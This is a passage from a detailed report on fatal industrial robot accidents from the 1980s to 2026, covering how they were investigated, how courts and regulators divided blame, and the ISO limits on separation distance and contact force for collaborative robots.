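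The robot articles of 1983 placed every duty on the employer, who might not know which hazards the designers had left in the cell. The disclosure that Hoshi and colleagues proposed could tell the employer, for example, that clearing a certain sensor makes the arm move. After an accident, investigators could also use it to check whether the designers had known about the hazard. But disclosing a hazard protects workers less than removing it, and a company that had disclosed a risk could argue that the employer was now responsible for it. The proposal would have improved the evidence about blame without necessarily making the cell safer.

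Accidents in Germany also often happened during fault clearing. Umbreit (2021), a safety specialist at a German accident insurer, reports in slides in *Industrierobotik* that more than three quarters of accidents at robot installations from 2010 to 2018 happened while someone was clearing a fault. The same slide sorts the causes into categories such as "loss of control" of a machine and uncoordinated or unsuitable movement. These categories describe the final moments of an accident. Knowing the task is more useful to an integrator, who can design a procedure for clearing jams but can't do much about uncoordinated movement in general.

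Korean researchers have collected larger sets of accidents. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) examined 369 Korean accidents in which robots injured operators. They asked why such accidents kept happening at workplaces that already had control measures, and proposed changes to how companies assess robot risks. A separate analysis, *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, sorted 303 accident reports into seven patterns and attributed more than 60 per cent to "unexpected activation".

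That phrase describes what the victim expected, and it can cover several kinds of failure. If a robot started unexpectedly because a colleague pressed a button, an investigator might examine the restart procedure. If it started because the victim cleared a sensor, the investigator might examine the cell's design, and if a false signal reached the controller, the electronics. The category helps a safety manager decide where to look, but it does not show who could have prevented the accident.

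### What a short accident summary omits

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old American employee entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor. According to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in an online register of robot incidents, the employee then told the operator to restart the equipment, in order to watch the robots move and confirm that the problem was fixed. The three robots completed two cycles normally. During the third cycle, the employee entered the area around one robot, and its arm pushed the employee's head onto a jig, a device that holds parts in position. A probe on the jig pierced the employee's skull.

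The most visible cause is the employee's decision to approach a moving robot, but there is no reason for it in the summary. It is also unclear whether the employee had left the cell before the restart. If not, an investigator would need to know how the operator was able to start three robots with somebody inside. The gate might have had no interlock, somebody might have bypassed the interlock, or the plant might have been relying on the exception in the American standard for checking a program with someone inside.

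A Korean case study contains more of this information. In April 2002, a press-shuttle robot, which carries parts between presses, stopped at a factory making computer monitor frames. According to the case study, a worker went between two presses to check a sensor, and the robot suddenly moved and drove the worker's head against a die. The table compares this account with the American summary.

| Detail | United States, 2018 | South Korea, 2002 |
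|---|---|---|
| Task | Confirming that a sensor adjustment had worked | Checking a sensor after the robot stopped |
| Fence and gate | Not stated | No fence, and no interlock at the entrance |
| Power | On, after the operator restarted the robots | On, because nobody had cut the main supply |
| Start of the fatal movement | Part of the third cycle after the restart | Not explained |
| Training | Not stated | Unskilled worker; the employer had not provided safety training |
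| Production pressure | Not stated | Not stated |

The Korean account also starts with what people did. Its main causes are checking a running machine, leaving the power on, not wearing a helmet and letting an unskilled worker do the job. The missing fence and interlock appear in a diagram that sorts the causes under management, equipment and people, and again in the recommendations. An investigator who has to fill in the equipment part of such a diagram can't easily leave out the fence. This supports Sanders and colleagues' request for structured narratives, although investigators are likely to leave out production pressure if the form has no place for it.

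Who investigates also affects what the records show about causes. OSHA inspects the site after some severe injuries, but after others it asks the employer to investigate and report its proposed remedies. OSHA staff then enter the details in a database. An employer can easily find out what the injured person did, but it may face a citation if it reports a missing guard. In one of OSHA's published examples, which did not involve a robot, an employee was "attempting to unjam a cocoa shell process machine" when it caught the employee's hand. The account includes nothing about a guard or why the machine still had power.

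OSHA staff also contribute to this pattern, since they wrote the summary of the 2018 death and others like it. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* for a death in 1994 describes a man adjusting a machine for a different size of wheel. He was holding the robot's controls and "apparently activated the robot" as he bent over to check the settings. The robot came in to collect the wheel and crushed him against it. If he was using a pendant in teach mode, the arm should have moved slowly and stopped when he released the switch. The summary does not give the mode, so we can't tell whether the main problem was his grip on the controls or the way they worked.

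A few extra facts can change how a reader understands an accident. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a safety blog post, describes the death of an 18-year-old worker on 2 December 2024. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as he went in to work on another sensor. While he was cleaning it, a colleague who did not know he was there reset the machine from the control panel. The worker who died had also entered a cell without preventing a restart, but the description of the reset immediately raises the question of why the panel allowed one. Umbreit's slides state that a person at the reset button must have a clear view of the danger zone, and that nobody should be able to reach the button from inside it.

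### Codes for robots and figures for exposure

In 2019, NIOSH and Washington State staff complained that robot injuries had no standard codes. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) wrote in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that this made it hard to tell how often the injuries happened. Washington's investigators had to search injury data and inspectors' reports for keywords. Layne reported in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. Suresh and colleagues still used keywords in 2026 because the older claims had no such codes. Any new codes would help only with later accidents unless somebody recoded the old files.

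Japanese officials now record robots separately, at least in some reports of deaths. The Shizuoka labour bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026) lists the death of a temporary worker at a plant making vehicle parts or similar transport equipment. In June 2025, the worker leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died in January 2026. The bureau entered "industrial robot" as the object that caused the death, a category that Japanese accident reports lacked in 1982. The entry makes the death easy to count, but the bureau did not explain in its short description why the robot could move.

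A robot accident rate is usually the number of accidents divided by the number of robots. *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, an article by the collaborative robot maker Universal Robots, uses German insurance figures that Umbreit supplied. In 2018, Germany had 169 robot accidents that kept someone off work for at least three days, out of 35,732 such accidents with stationary machinery. The company divided each year's accidents by the estimated number of robots in use. It found about one accident for every 2,300 robots in 2020, and the rate had been falling by 6 or 7 per cent a year.

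Universal Robots has an interest in showing that robots are safe, but its accident data come from the insurers. Its rate is far below the early Swedish figure of one accident per 45 robots a year. Some of that difference must be due to definitions, since the Swedish survey did not require three days off work. The company compares its figure with an 8 per cent yearly risk of a forklift accident in the United States, which may be based on a different kind of accident.

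Layne found nine robot-related deaths in the United States from 2013 to 2017, or 1.8 a year. EHS Today's *OSHA, Trade Group Update Safety Guide for Working with Robots* reports an estimate of more than 310,000 industrial robots in US factories around 2021. Dividing deaths by robots gives a rough rate of about six deaths a year per million robots. The true rate for 2013 to 2017 was probably higher, because factories had fewer robots then. But some of the nine deaths may have involved mobile robots, which the estimate of 310,000 may not include.

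The number of robots is a poor measure of exposure, because people enter the cell far more often when a robot jams every hour than when it runs for a month without a jam. The calculation Sato published in 1986 used the number of entries and the time people spent inside, but none of these national records contains either. If robots became more reliable, accidents per robot would fall even if each entry remained as dangerous as before. Without data on entries, the records also cannot show whether most accidents happen during fault clearing because it is especially dangerous or because it is the main reason people go in.

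Some economists have studied how robots affect injuries from all causes. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. Robots can prevent injuries by taking over heavy or dangerous jobs. A plant could therefore become safer overall while the few people who clear robot jams face a serious risk.

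### The investigators who remain

FACE reports can supply much of what the national records lack, but they cover few robot deaths. Besides the die-casting death of 1984, Layne cites three. In one, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. In another, a moulding machine started its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. The third involved a laser-guided forklift. Layne writes that in all of these cases the robot still had power and nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out. That is accurate, but it doesn't address whether the design of the sensor and the automatic cycle played a part.

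Seven states had agreements with NIOSH to carry out such investigations in 2019, according to Schoonover and colleagues. NIOSH did not regain all its staff when the 2025 layoffs were reversed. The US health department reinstated 328 people in May 2025, according to *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency's Future*, an article from LHSFNA, a construction workers' safety fund. More than 600 others got their jobs back in January 2026. ISHN's *Wonderful news 600 NIOSH employees are reinstated* (2026) reported that the January reinstatement covered every division, but that 233 people, about 22 per cent of the staff, had left during the previous year.

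Congress then gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the 2026 financial year, according to UCSF, but the funding did not immediately make up for the staff who had left. In February, AIHA's *Preserve NIOSH* (2026), a campaign document from an association of workplace-health professionals, described many departments and programmes as short-staffed and said the institute was assessing what it could still do.

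These figures cover the whole institute, so they do not show how many FACE investigators remain or how many robot deaths they can examine. Even a small loss could matter, because the United States records only one or two robot deaths in a typical year and FACE investigates only some of them. If the programme misses a few, several years could pass without a new public report that describes the cell, the restart procedure and the instructions the worker had received.

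## How blame was divided once integrators built the cells, 2006 to 2026

Many plants that wanted robots in the 2000s bought the arms from one company and hired another to build them into a production line. The international standard, ISO 10218, changed to reflect this. Its 2006 edition had only a first part, which covered the robot itself. In 2011 ISO updated that part and added a second on robot systems and integration, which gave the company that built the cell its own duties. In the United States, the Robotic Industries Association adopted both parts together as R15.06-2012.

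Risk assessment had been optional under the American edition of 1999. The 2012 edition requires integrators to assess the risks of every application, and OSHA would like the employer and the workers to take part. Together with OSHA's rules on lockout, the standard divides the main tasks roughly like this:

| Task | Manufacturer | Integrator | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot design | Designs the arm, controller and built-in safety functions | Chooses a robot that suits the job | Describes the job |
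| Risk assessment of the cell | Assesses the robot alone | Assesses the whole cell, task by task | Takes part, and checks the result before accepting the cell |
| Information on remaining risk | Supplies it with the robot | Supplies it with the finished cell | Turns it into working procedures |
| Training | Supplies operating and maintenance information | Explains the assessment to managers and workers | Trains workers and checks that they can do the job safely |
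| Lockout | Provides a way to isolate the robot's power | Provides a way to isolate the cell's power | Writes the procedure, supplies the locks and enforces their use |

R15.06 is voluntary, so OSHA advises employers to require compliance with it in the integrator's contract. An employer can later check whether the cell's safety settings have changed by using a checksum, a number that the controller computes from those settings. After an accident, a record of these checksums could help show whether the cell still had the settings the integrator delivered.

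The table has no column for contractors, staffing agencies or the plant's customers, although in four of the six cases that follow, the victim did not work directly for the company running the plant.

### Wanda Holbrook and the lowered wall

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia Main, a Michigan plant that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of the plant, held the Ford contract. It bought the robots from the Japanese manufacturer FANUC and hired the Canadian integrator Prodomax to design, build and install the assembly lines. The most detailed public account of Holbrook's death is in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), an opinion by Judge Hala Jarbou of the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan.

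The line had six enclosed zones, with retractable walls between them. Robots in zone 130 placed hitches in fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them. A robot in zone 150 then lifted the hitches out to cool. During production, the walls stayed partly lowered so parts could pass.

To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose, closing it off from the neighbouring zones, which kept running. The worker then opened the door and put a lock on it to keep it from closing.

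On 7 July 2015, the robot in zone 150 reached over the lowered wall for a hitch that sat crookedly in its fixture. It could not pull the hitch out and stopped, stretched across the wall. Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that Holbrook probably entered zone 150, diagnosed the fault, and then climbed over the wall into zone 140, where she needed to be to guide the robot free with the teach pendant. She should have entered zone 140 through its own door. Because she did not, zone 140 still had power, and nothing closed it off from zone 130.

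Once she had moved the stuck robot, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture, although it held a hitch. They were so sensitive that a part shifting four millimetres could produce this signal. A robot from zone 130 brought in the next hitch and crushed her head against the one already there. The welding robots then started on the new hitch and burned her face.

Shutting down zone 150 should have raised the wall and stopped her from climbing over it. But the fault that she had come to clear had left the robot lying across the wall, so it could not rise. A raised platform stood in front of the wall, and from there the lowered wall was only 37 inches (94 centimetres) high.

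Within hours of the accident, the line had a new program that stopped zones 130, 140 and 150 together when any one door was opened. If the original program had done this, the robot from zone 130 would almost certainly have stayed where it was, provided the door behind Holbrook remained open. The original program had kept more of the line producing while someone worked in one zone.

Inspectors fined Ventra $7,000 in January 2016 for a serious violation. According to Food Manufacturing, the inspectors had found that the company was not using lockout when Holbrook went in. The fine was for the employer's part in the accident and did not settle whether opening one door should have stopped the whole line.

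### Who was left in the Holbrook lawsuit

Holbrook's husband, William, sued five other companies in March 2017. According to Courthouse News, he named FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric as makers of the robots and alleged that Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax helped with the installation. Ventra was not a defendant. The exclusive remedy rule protected it as the employer, as it had protected Ford in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*.

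It took years to establish which companies belonged in the case. In September 2018, one robot maker asked the court to release it, and the court did so in August 2019. *It Wasn't Me* (2019), an article on the ruling by the law firm Butler Snow, says that the company's engineer had joined an informal inspection of the site and found none of its robots near where Holbrook died. The two FANUC companies left the case in June 2021 by agreement between the parties, so no court ruled on whether their robots were defective.

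The next dispute was over whether the program that told the robots when to move and which zones to stop was a product. William Holbrook argued that it was not, and that he could therefore sue over it for ordinary negligence. The two remaining defendants, Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate, argued that it was. That classification favored them because Michigan's product liability statute limits damages and replaces ordinary negligence claims.

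Judge Jarbou agreed with the companies, reasoning that the program was a component of a product and part of the line's design because nothing on the line would have moved as intended without it. The law firm Faegre Drinker pointed out in *Software Liability* (2022) that courts had largely declined to treat software as a product and that this ruling might be an outlier. New EU liability legislation settles whether software counts as a product in Europe.

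The ruling released Flex-N-Gate, which had commissioned the line and bought the robots, from any further liability to Holbrook's family in the case. Both sides agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under the statute, and the only other claim against it was the negligence claim. Its separate claim against Prodomax was still pending.

Prodomax argued that Wanda Holbrook had misused the line. Under the Michigan statute, a manufacturer is not liable for harm from misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which the judge decides rather than the jury. William Holbrook accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. But Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to "prevent a person from" crossing between zones as Wanda had. Judge Jarbou concluded that Prodomax had foreseen exactly this misuse.

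The company replied that it had received no reports of people climbing the walls, and that nobody could have expected an experienced technician to do something so dangerous. It also argued that no design can stop a user who is determined to defeat the safeguards. The judge thought this might be true but was irrelevant to the defence Prodomax had chosen. A different part of the statute protects products with dangers that nobody can remove without spoiling the product's usefulness, and the judge gave a chainsaw as an example.

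It is somewhat uncomfortable to use a company's precaution as evidence against it. An integrator that had never thought about climbing could have claimed ignorance, though the claim would have been weak. The Michigan test also covers misuse that a manufacturer *should* have known about when it made the product, and a platform beside a waist-high wall is easy to notice. The ruling removed only one defence. The family still had to prove that the design was defective, and Judge Jarbou allowed that the line might have been "as safe as could be reasonably expected".

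The four product liability claims against Prodomax survived. Law360's list of its coverage, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, ends on the day of the ruling, 20 September 2021, and includes no verdict. At a trial, Prodomax could have asked the jury to assign part of the fault to Ventra, an option Litton did not have in 1983. By the court's account, a sensor probably gave a false reading, but the arm that killed Holbrook was following its program. Law360's headlines and summaries, however, call the robot "malfunctioning" and "wayward".

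### Regina Elsea and the supervisors at Ajin

Regina Elsea, aged 20, had worked for about three months at Ajin USA in Cusseta, Alabama, which stamped metal parts for Hyundai and Kia cars. A staffing agency, Alliance Total Solutions, had placed her there. On 18 June 2016 the assembly line stopped, and she and three co-workers went into a robot cell to clear a sensor fault. A robot restarted and pinned her against another machine. She died the next day.

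None of the people in the cell had locked out the power. Nobody knows why Holbrook ignored the procedure, but there was evidence about lockout practice across the Ajin plant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident while their supervisors were present. The supervisors did not stop them, and on two other occasions entered without lockout themselves. Ajin's lockout procedures were in writing, but the company had known for at least two years that supervisors did not effectively enforce them.

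An investigator who looked only at Elsea's entry would find a new worker breaking a safety rule, and would miss that everyone around her, including supervisors, had been doing the same in the preceding 15 minutes. OSHA also cited Ajin for failing to provide safety locks, so she may not have been able to follow the written procedure.

OSHA announced its citations in December 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), inspectors cited repeated instances of the same failing separately and classed them as wilful. OSHA proposed $2,565,621 in penalties, almost all of it for Ajin. It also cited Alliance and a second agency, Joynus Staffing, because neither had made sure the workers it supplied had locks and used lockout procedures.

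Ajin contested the citations, claiming among other things that OSHA had singled it out because of anti-Korean bias. An administrative law judge rejected most of its case in February 2023, almost seven years after the death. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) puts the final penalty at more than $1.3 million. Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023) puts it at $1,072,498 and reports that the decision vacated one citation and its penalties. The department's count of violations at Ajin had also grown from 23 in 2016 to 51, an increase its announcement does not explain.

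The criminal case ended sooner. In November 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout standard and causing a death. The offence was only a misdemeanour (Insurance Journal, 2020). The court fined Ajin $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. It also put the company on probation for three years, with weekly lockout inspections, an outside auditor and a way for employees to report hazards anonymously. The announcement mentions no charges against any manager or supervisor.

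In the meantime, Elsea's mother had filed a wrongful-death suit against Ajin and Joynus (Beasley Allen, 2016). US courts often treat a company that directs an agency worker as a second employer with the same protection from lawsuits, which is an obstacle to suing the plant. Her lawyers, Beasley Allen, still described the suit as unresolved in *$1.3 Million OSHA Fine in Our Fatal On-the-Job Product Liability Case*, published after the penalty ruling. Ajin had pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking a safety standard, which a company can do without intending to hurt anyone, but the firm wrote in the article that Ajin had pleaded guilty to "intentionally causing" Elsea's death.

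The Justice and Labor departments did not explain in their announcements what restarted the robot. They did not need to, because Ajin was guilty if it had wilfully let people in without lockout, whatever caused the restart. But an integrator would want to know whether someone pressed a button or whether clearing the sensor fault was enough to set the arm moving. If clearing the fault was enough, the design had a weakness known since Kawaguchi and colleagues described the "condition-waiting stop" in 1982.

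### Deaths during set-up and testing

Integrators' own staff and other contractors often have to enter a cell before production begins, and they may be standing next to the arm when they find a mistake in the cell's design or assembly. OSHA warns that such mistakes first become apparent during installation and testing.

A robot killed a 21- or 22-year-old contractor at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, at the end of June 2015. Johnson (2015), in *Robot Crushes Contractor to Death at VW Motor Plant in Germany*, reported that he was setting up the robot for a new production line. The arm gripped him and pressed him against a metal plate, crushing his chest. He was inside the safety cage. A second contractor, who was standing outside it, was unhurt.

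Within days, a Volkswagen spokesman blamed human error, which Controls Drives Automation's *Robot kills worker at VW plant* (2015) presented as an initial conclusion. The spokesman did not say whose error it was, and it could have been the victim's, his colleague's, or that of whoever planned the work. Prosecutors also opened an inquiry, which some reports treated as a sign of suspected crime. But according to GantNews' *Car assembly line robot kills worker in Germany* (2015), they had to rule out a crime before they could release the body.

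Nearly five months later, three senior NIOSH staff wrote in *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* that the cause was still unclear and could have been an engineering error or a human one (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, 2015). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, nevertheless records that Volkswagen determined the death was due to human error. Its entry presents the company's first guess as a finding without giving any new evidence, and also notes that no AI was linked to the robot. None of these accounts gives the result of the prosecutors' inquiry, so the case still has no publicly established cause.

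In November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong county, South Korea. News agencies reported that he worked for a robotics company and was checking a sensor before a test run. The robot, which stacked boxes of peppers on pallets, gripped him and pushed him against a conveyor, crushing his face and chest.

Many headlines said that the robot had mistaken the man for a box, but a robot may simply close its gripper wherever a sensor signals that an object is present, without identifying the object. Police said they would investigate the site's safety managers for possible negligence. The early reports did not establish why the robot could move at a dangerous speed while he was within its reach. A technician can't test a live sensor with the power locked out, so the explanation would have to cover the robot's mode and speed, and who could start it.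 No final ruling in the case is widely known.

A third death during testing occurred in the same county in September 2026, at a plant of Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. This account comes from early statements by the police, the labour ministry and the company, reported in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026). On 21 September, workers were testing the stacking of export products on pallets when the robotic equipment developed a problem. They stopped it, dealt with the problem and were told to leave the area. A contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, when the equipment restarted and crushed his upper body.

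He had surgery for a fractured spine and died on 25 September. Ottogi said he had developed blood poisoning and acute kidney failure during treatment. On the day he died, the labour ministry ordered work at the site to stop. The police are examining whether the company was negligent, and the ministry is investigating possible breaches of two safety laws.

It is too early to name a cause. The reported sequence of events suggests that whoever restarted the equipment did not know the man was there. He may not have heard the instruction, or the person at the controls may not have been able to see him. Investigators need to establish whether the contractor or Ottogi SF was directing the test, since both may have had duties to him.

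### The robot that Tesla's staff took apart

A robot can injure someone even when no program is running. On 22 July 2023, Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, was helping an engineer dismantle a FANUC robot. According to his complaint, as reported by Manufacturing Dive, the engineer was trying to remove a motor at the base to reach the cables and hoses inside. The arm suddenly released with the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds (3,600 kilograms), threw Hinterdobler to the floor and knocked him unconscious.

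*Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* (Rohrlich, 2025) described the robot as out of control, but the complaint suggests a more mechanical explanation. A counterbalance stores energy to help hold up a heavy arm. If a motor or its brake was also holding the joint, removing the motor would have freed the arm to move. Cutting the electricity does not remove the stored energy, so someone has to block the arm or release the energy before removing the motor. The robot's manufacturer is best placed to know how.

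Hinterdobler sued Tesla and FANUC for $51 million, including about $1 million in medical expenses so far. He alleges that Tesla had moved the robot to an area not designated for such equipment, and that the company introduced new rigging and safety procedures after the accident. He also believes Tesla has a video of the accident and says the company has not let him see it. Such a video would be the best evidence of how the accident happened.

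Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claims against it under California's exclusive remedy rule. That defence can succeed even if Tesla prepared the job badly. If it does, only FANUC of the two companies will remain a defendant, even if the move and the missing procedures contributed most to the injury. The suit went from state to federal court in September 2025. No ruling on who caused the accident is known, and the complaint's account remains one side's allegations.

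### Changes after delivery

The Tesla case also raises the best argument that manufacturers and integrators have, which is that they do not control a robot or cell after they deliver it. An employer can move it, rewrite its program or remove a fence, and workers can tie back an interlock. If the company that built the equipment had to pay for injuries caused by these changes, it would be paying for other people's decisions, and employers would have less reason to maintain the safeguards they had bought.

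This argument holds up to a point under Michigan's statute, which protects manufacturers from liability for alterations and misuse unless the alteration or misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The parties then dispute how precisely a company must be able to predict what went wrong. Prodomax wanted the court to ask whether anyone could have expected this technician to take such a risk. Judge Jarbou instead asked whether the company had expected people to cross between zones, which is easier for a plaintiff to prove. Hinterdobler's lawyers have prepared for the same dispute by alleging that the Tesla workers handled the robot in a "reasonably foreseeable manner".

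The broader question is fairer to injured workers, at least for faults that stop production. Surveys and accident reports had shown since the early 1980s that people enter robot cells to clear such faults, so an integrator building a line in the 2010s should have expected it. The integrator would have found it harder to predict the exact route, or that supervisors would watch their staff ignore lockout for two years. The Michigan test depends on what a manufacturer knew or should have known when it made the product, so bad habits that develop later at one plant are weak evidence against the designer.

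A safeguard can be adequate even when a shortcut is foreseeable. It is better judged by comparing the actual cell with a feasible alternative, including what that alternative would have cost. In Holbrook's case, the program could be changed within hours, which suggests that the technical obstacle was small. The cost in lost production is harder to judge, because every entry would now stop several zones and the published ruling gives no figure for the loss.

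### What the different forums could decide

Robots that still had power crushed both Holbrook and Elsea, and both employers had written lockout procedures. Yet Ventra was fined $7,000 after Holbrook's death, while Ajin's penalties after Elsea's were at least 150 times that. Inspectors classed Ventra's violation as serious. At Ajin, they could show that supervisors knew workers were skipping lockout, and they multiplied the penalties by citing instances separately. These differences explain the gap, which doesn't measure how much each employer's conduct contributed to a death.

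Different proceedings also uncovered different facts. The Holbrook suit was about a product, so lawyers questioned engineers about walls, sensors and programming, and the public record shows that a shift of four millimetres could make a fixture seem empty. The Ajin prosecution was about a wilful violation, and it revealed how often people had entered cells without lockout. There is no comparable public account of the sensors at Ajin or the supervisors at Ventra. Readers could easily attribute Holbrook's death to design and Elsea's to workplace culture, though each plant may have had both problems.

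Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, a senior executive who neglects certain safety duties can face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to one billion won if a worker dies as a result. The company can also be fined. The Act covers contractors' employees at sites the company controls, and the victims often work for another company. Until January 2024 it applied only to workplaces with at least 50 employees, so it would not have covered a small packing plant in 2023. According to 설, the Ottogi SF site is subject to the Act.

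Prosecutors using the Act have to look beyond the person who pressed the start button. They can ask whether executives provided the staff, money and procedures that would have made a restart with someone inside the cell unlikely. This avoids blaming a supervisor for a budget that somebody else set. But a missing management document is easier to prove than a poor line of sight from a control panel, so an executive could be found guilty of neglecting the paperwork even though a different layout would have done more to prevent the death.

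None of these proceedings tested an accusation that David Michaels, then the head of OSHA, made after Elsea's death. He said that Hyundai's and Kia's production targets often required their suppliers' workers to come in six or seven days a week, and that Ajin appeared to have cut corners to meet the targets. Michaels had travelled to Korea in 2015 to warn managers at both carmakers that their production policies were endangering these workers. Hyundai and Kia did not employ Elsea or build the cell, and OSHA did not cite them. To find out whether their targets contributed to her death, an investigator would have needed to know how long a lockout took at Ajin and what happened to supervisors whose lines fell behind.

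## Robots without fences and the limits set for contact, 2006 to 2026

Investigators of an accident in a fenced cell usually begin by asking why somebody was inside. In a collaborative application, the job itself puts a person within reach of a moving robot, for the whole shift when a worker and an arm assemble a product together. Of the three conditions in Sato's fault tree, only inadequate protection then distinguishes an accident from ordinary work. The investigator therefore has to find out what distance, speed or force the designers considered safe, whether the robot stayed within that limit, and whether the designers had good grounds for choosing it.

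Factories began using robots without fences gradually. According to NIOSH, the company Pilz launched a camera system in 2007 that slowed a robot when a worker approached and stopped it if the worker came too close. Universal Robots introduced a collaborative arm in 2009, at first only in Denmark and Germany. By December 2012, BMW had a slow-moving robot in South Carolina that glued insulation onto car doors while a worker held the material in place by hand.

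The standards took longer to adapt. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared successive editions of ISO 10218 and found that the 2011 edition listed four ways of keeping a collaborative application safe but did not explain how to carry them out. ISO supplied the details in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066.

### Four ways to share a space

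In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. Its motors may still have power, and a safety function checks that it does not move. To someone standing beside the arm, this looks just like the "condition-waiting stop" that Kawaguchi and colleagues warned about in 1982. But in a monitored stop the arm can restart only after a protective device finds the space empty, so an investigator would first check whether that device covered the whole space.

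In hand guiding, the arm moves only as the worker steers it, for example to lift a heavy part into position.

Speed and separation monitoring lets a person and a robot move at the same time but keeps them apart. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors a protective field and a warning field around it. The robot works at full speed while both are clear. When somebody enters the warning field, the robot slows in proportion to their distance from the protective field, so it moves at half speed when they are halfway across. It stops when they reach the protective field.

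Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but limits the force of the contact. Designers can keep the arm slow or light, round its edges, cover it with soft material and spread any contact over a larger surface.

### How far away the robot must stop

ISO/TS 15066 has a formula for speed and separation monitoring. It gives the protective separation distance, which is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving part of the robot system that could hurt them:

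$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) writes the first three terms as integrals of speed over time. If the person and the robot move at constant speeds until the robot brakes, the first two terms become speed multiplied by time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example for the UR10e, a collaborative arm. The robot moves at 5 metres per second, takes 0.004 seconds to react and then 0.1 seconds to stop. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that designers assume if they do not measure the person's speed.

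| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.104 = 0.166 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers before it begins to brake | 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.050 m |
| $C$ | Distance a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Left out |
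| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | Left out |
| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.00005 m |

The total is 0.236 metres, which is too short for a real cell. The example leaves out two terms because they depend on the sensor. Its braking distance is also inconsistent with its other figures, since an arm that slows evenly from 5 metres per second to a stop in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, not the 0.05 metres given. Correcting this raises the total to 0.44 metres, still without the sensor terms. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated 1.17 metres for another robot, using the highest speed the arm reached when unrestricted.

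The formula assumes that the person walks straight towards the robot and does nothing to avoid it. The distance therefore depends on how quickly the robot reacts, not on the worker's reactions as the teaching speed limits of the 1980s did. If the robot hits someone who was walking normally, carelessness is a poor explanation. Investigators would do better to check each term in the formula against what happened. A heavier gripper may have lengthened the braking distance, or a stack of boxes may have hidden the person from the scanner.

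The worker's movements matter if they were faster than the walking speed used in the formula. Walking accounts for 70 per cent of the distance in the original example. A person who stumbled towards the arm at twice that speed would cover another 17 centimetres before it stopped. Whether designers should have allowed for a stumble depends on whether it was foreseeable, which can't be determined from the formula.

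### Pain as the limit on contact

Power and force limiting needs a different kind of limit, on how hard a robot may press or hit a worker. ISO/TS 15066 sets this limit at the onset of pain for 29 points on the body and does not allow even slight injuries. According to the definitions reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, the specification distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. Designers have to consider both force and pressure, because a narrow edge can hurt at a force that would be harmless from a broad, padded surface.

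According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the pressure limits for clamping are based on tests of 100 people by Melia and colleagues, while the committee estimated the other limits from published research and treated them as preliminary. The tests used an algometer, which presses a small contact piece against the body until the person signals slight pain.

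Behrens and colleagues ran new tests to replace those estimates. They recruited 112 people of working age and tested 28 of the 29 points, leaving out the neck muscle because doctors thought a blow there could damage vital nerves. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a contact piece into the body at one millimetre per second. The participant pressed a switch at the first slight pain, and the piece sprang back. For collisions, the researchers swung a pendulum at the participant, a little faster each time, until the participant said it hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The researchers took about 29,000 measurements without injuring anyone.

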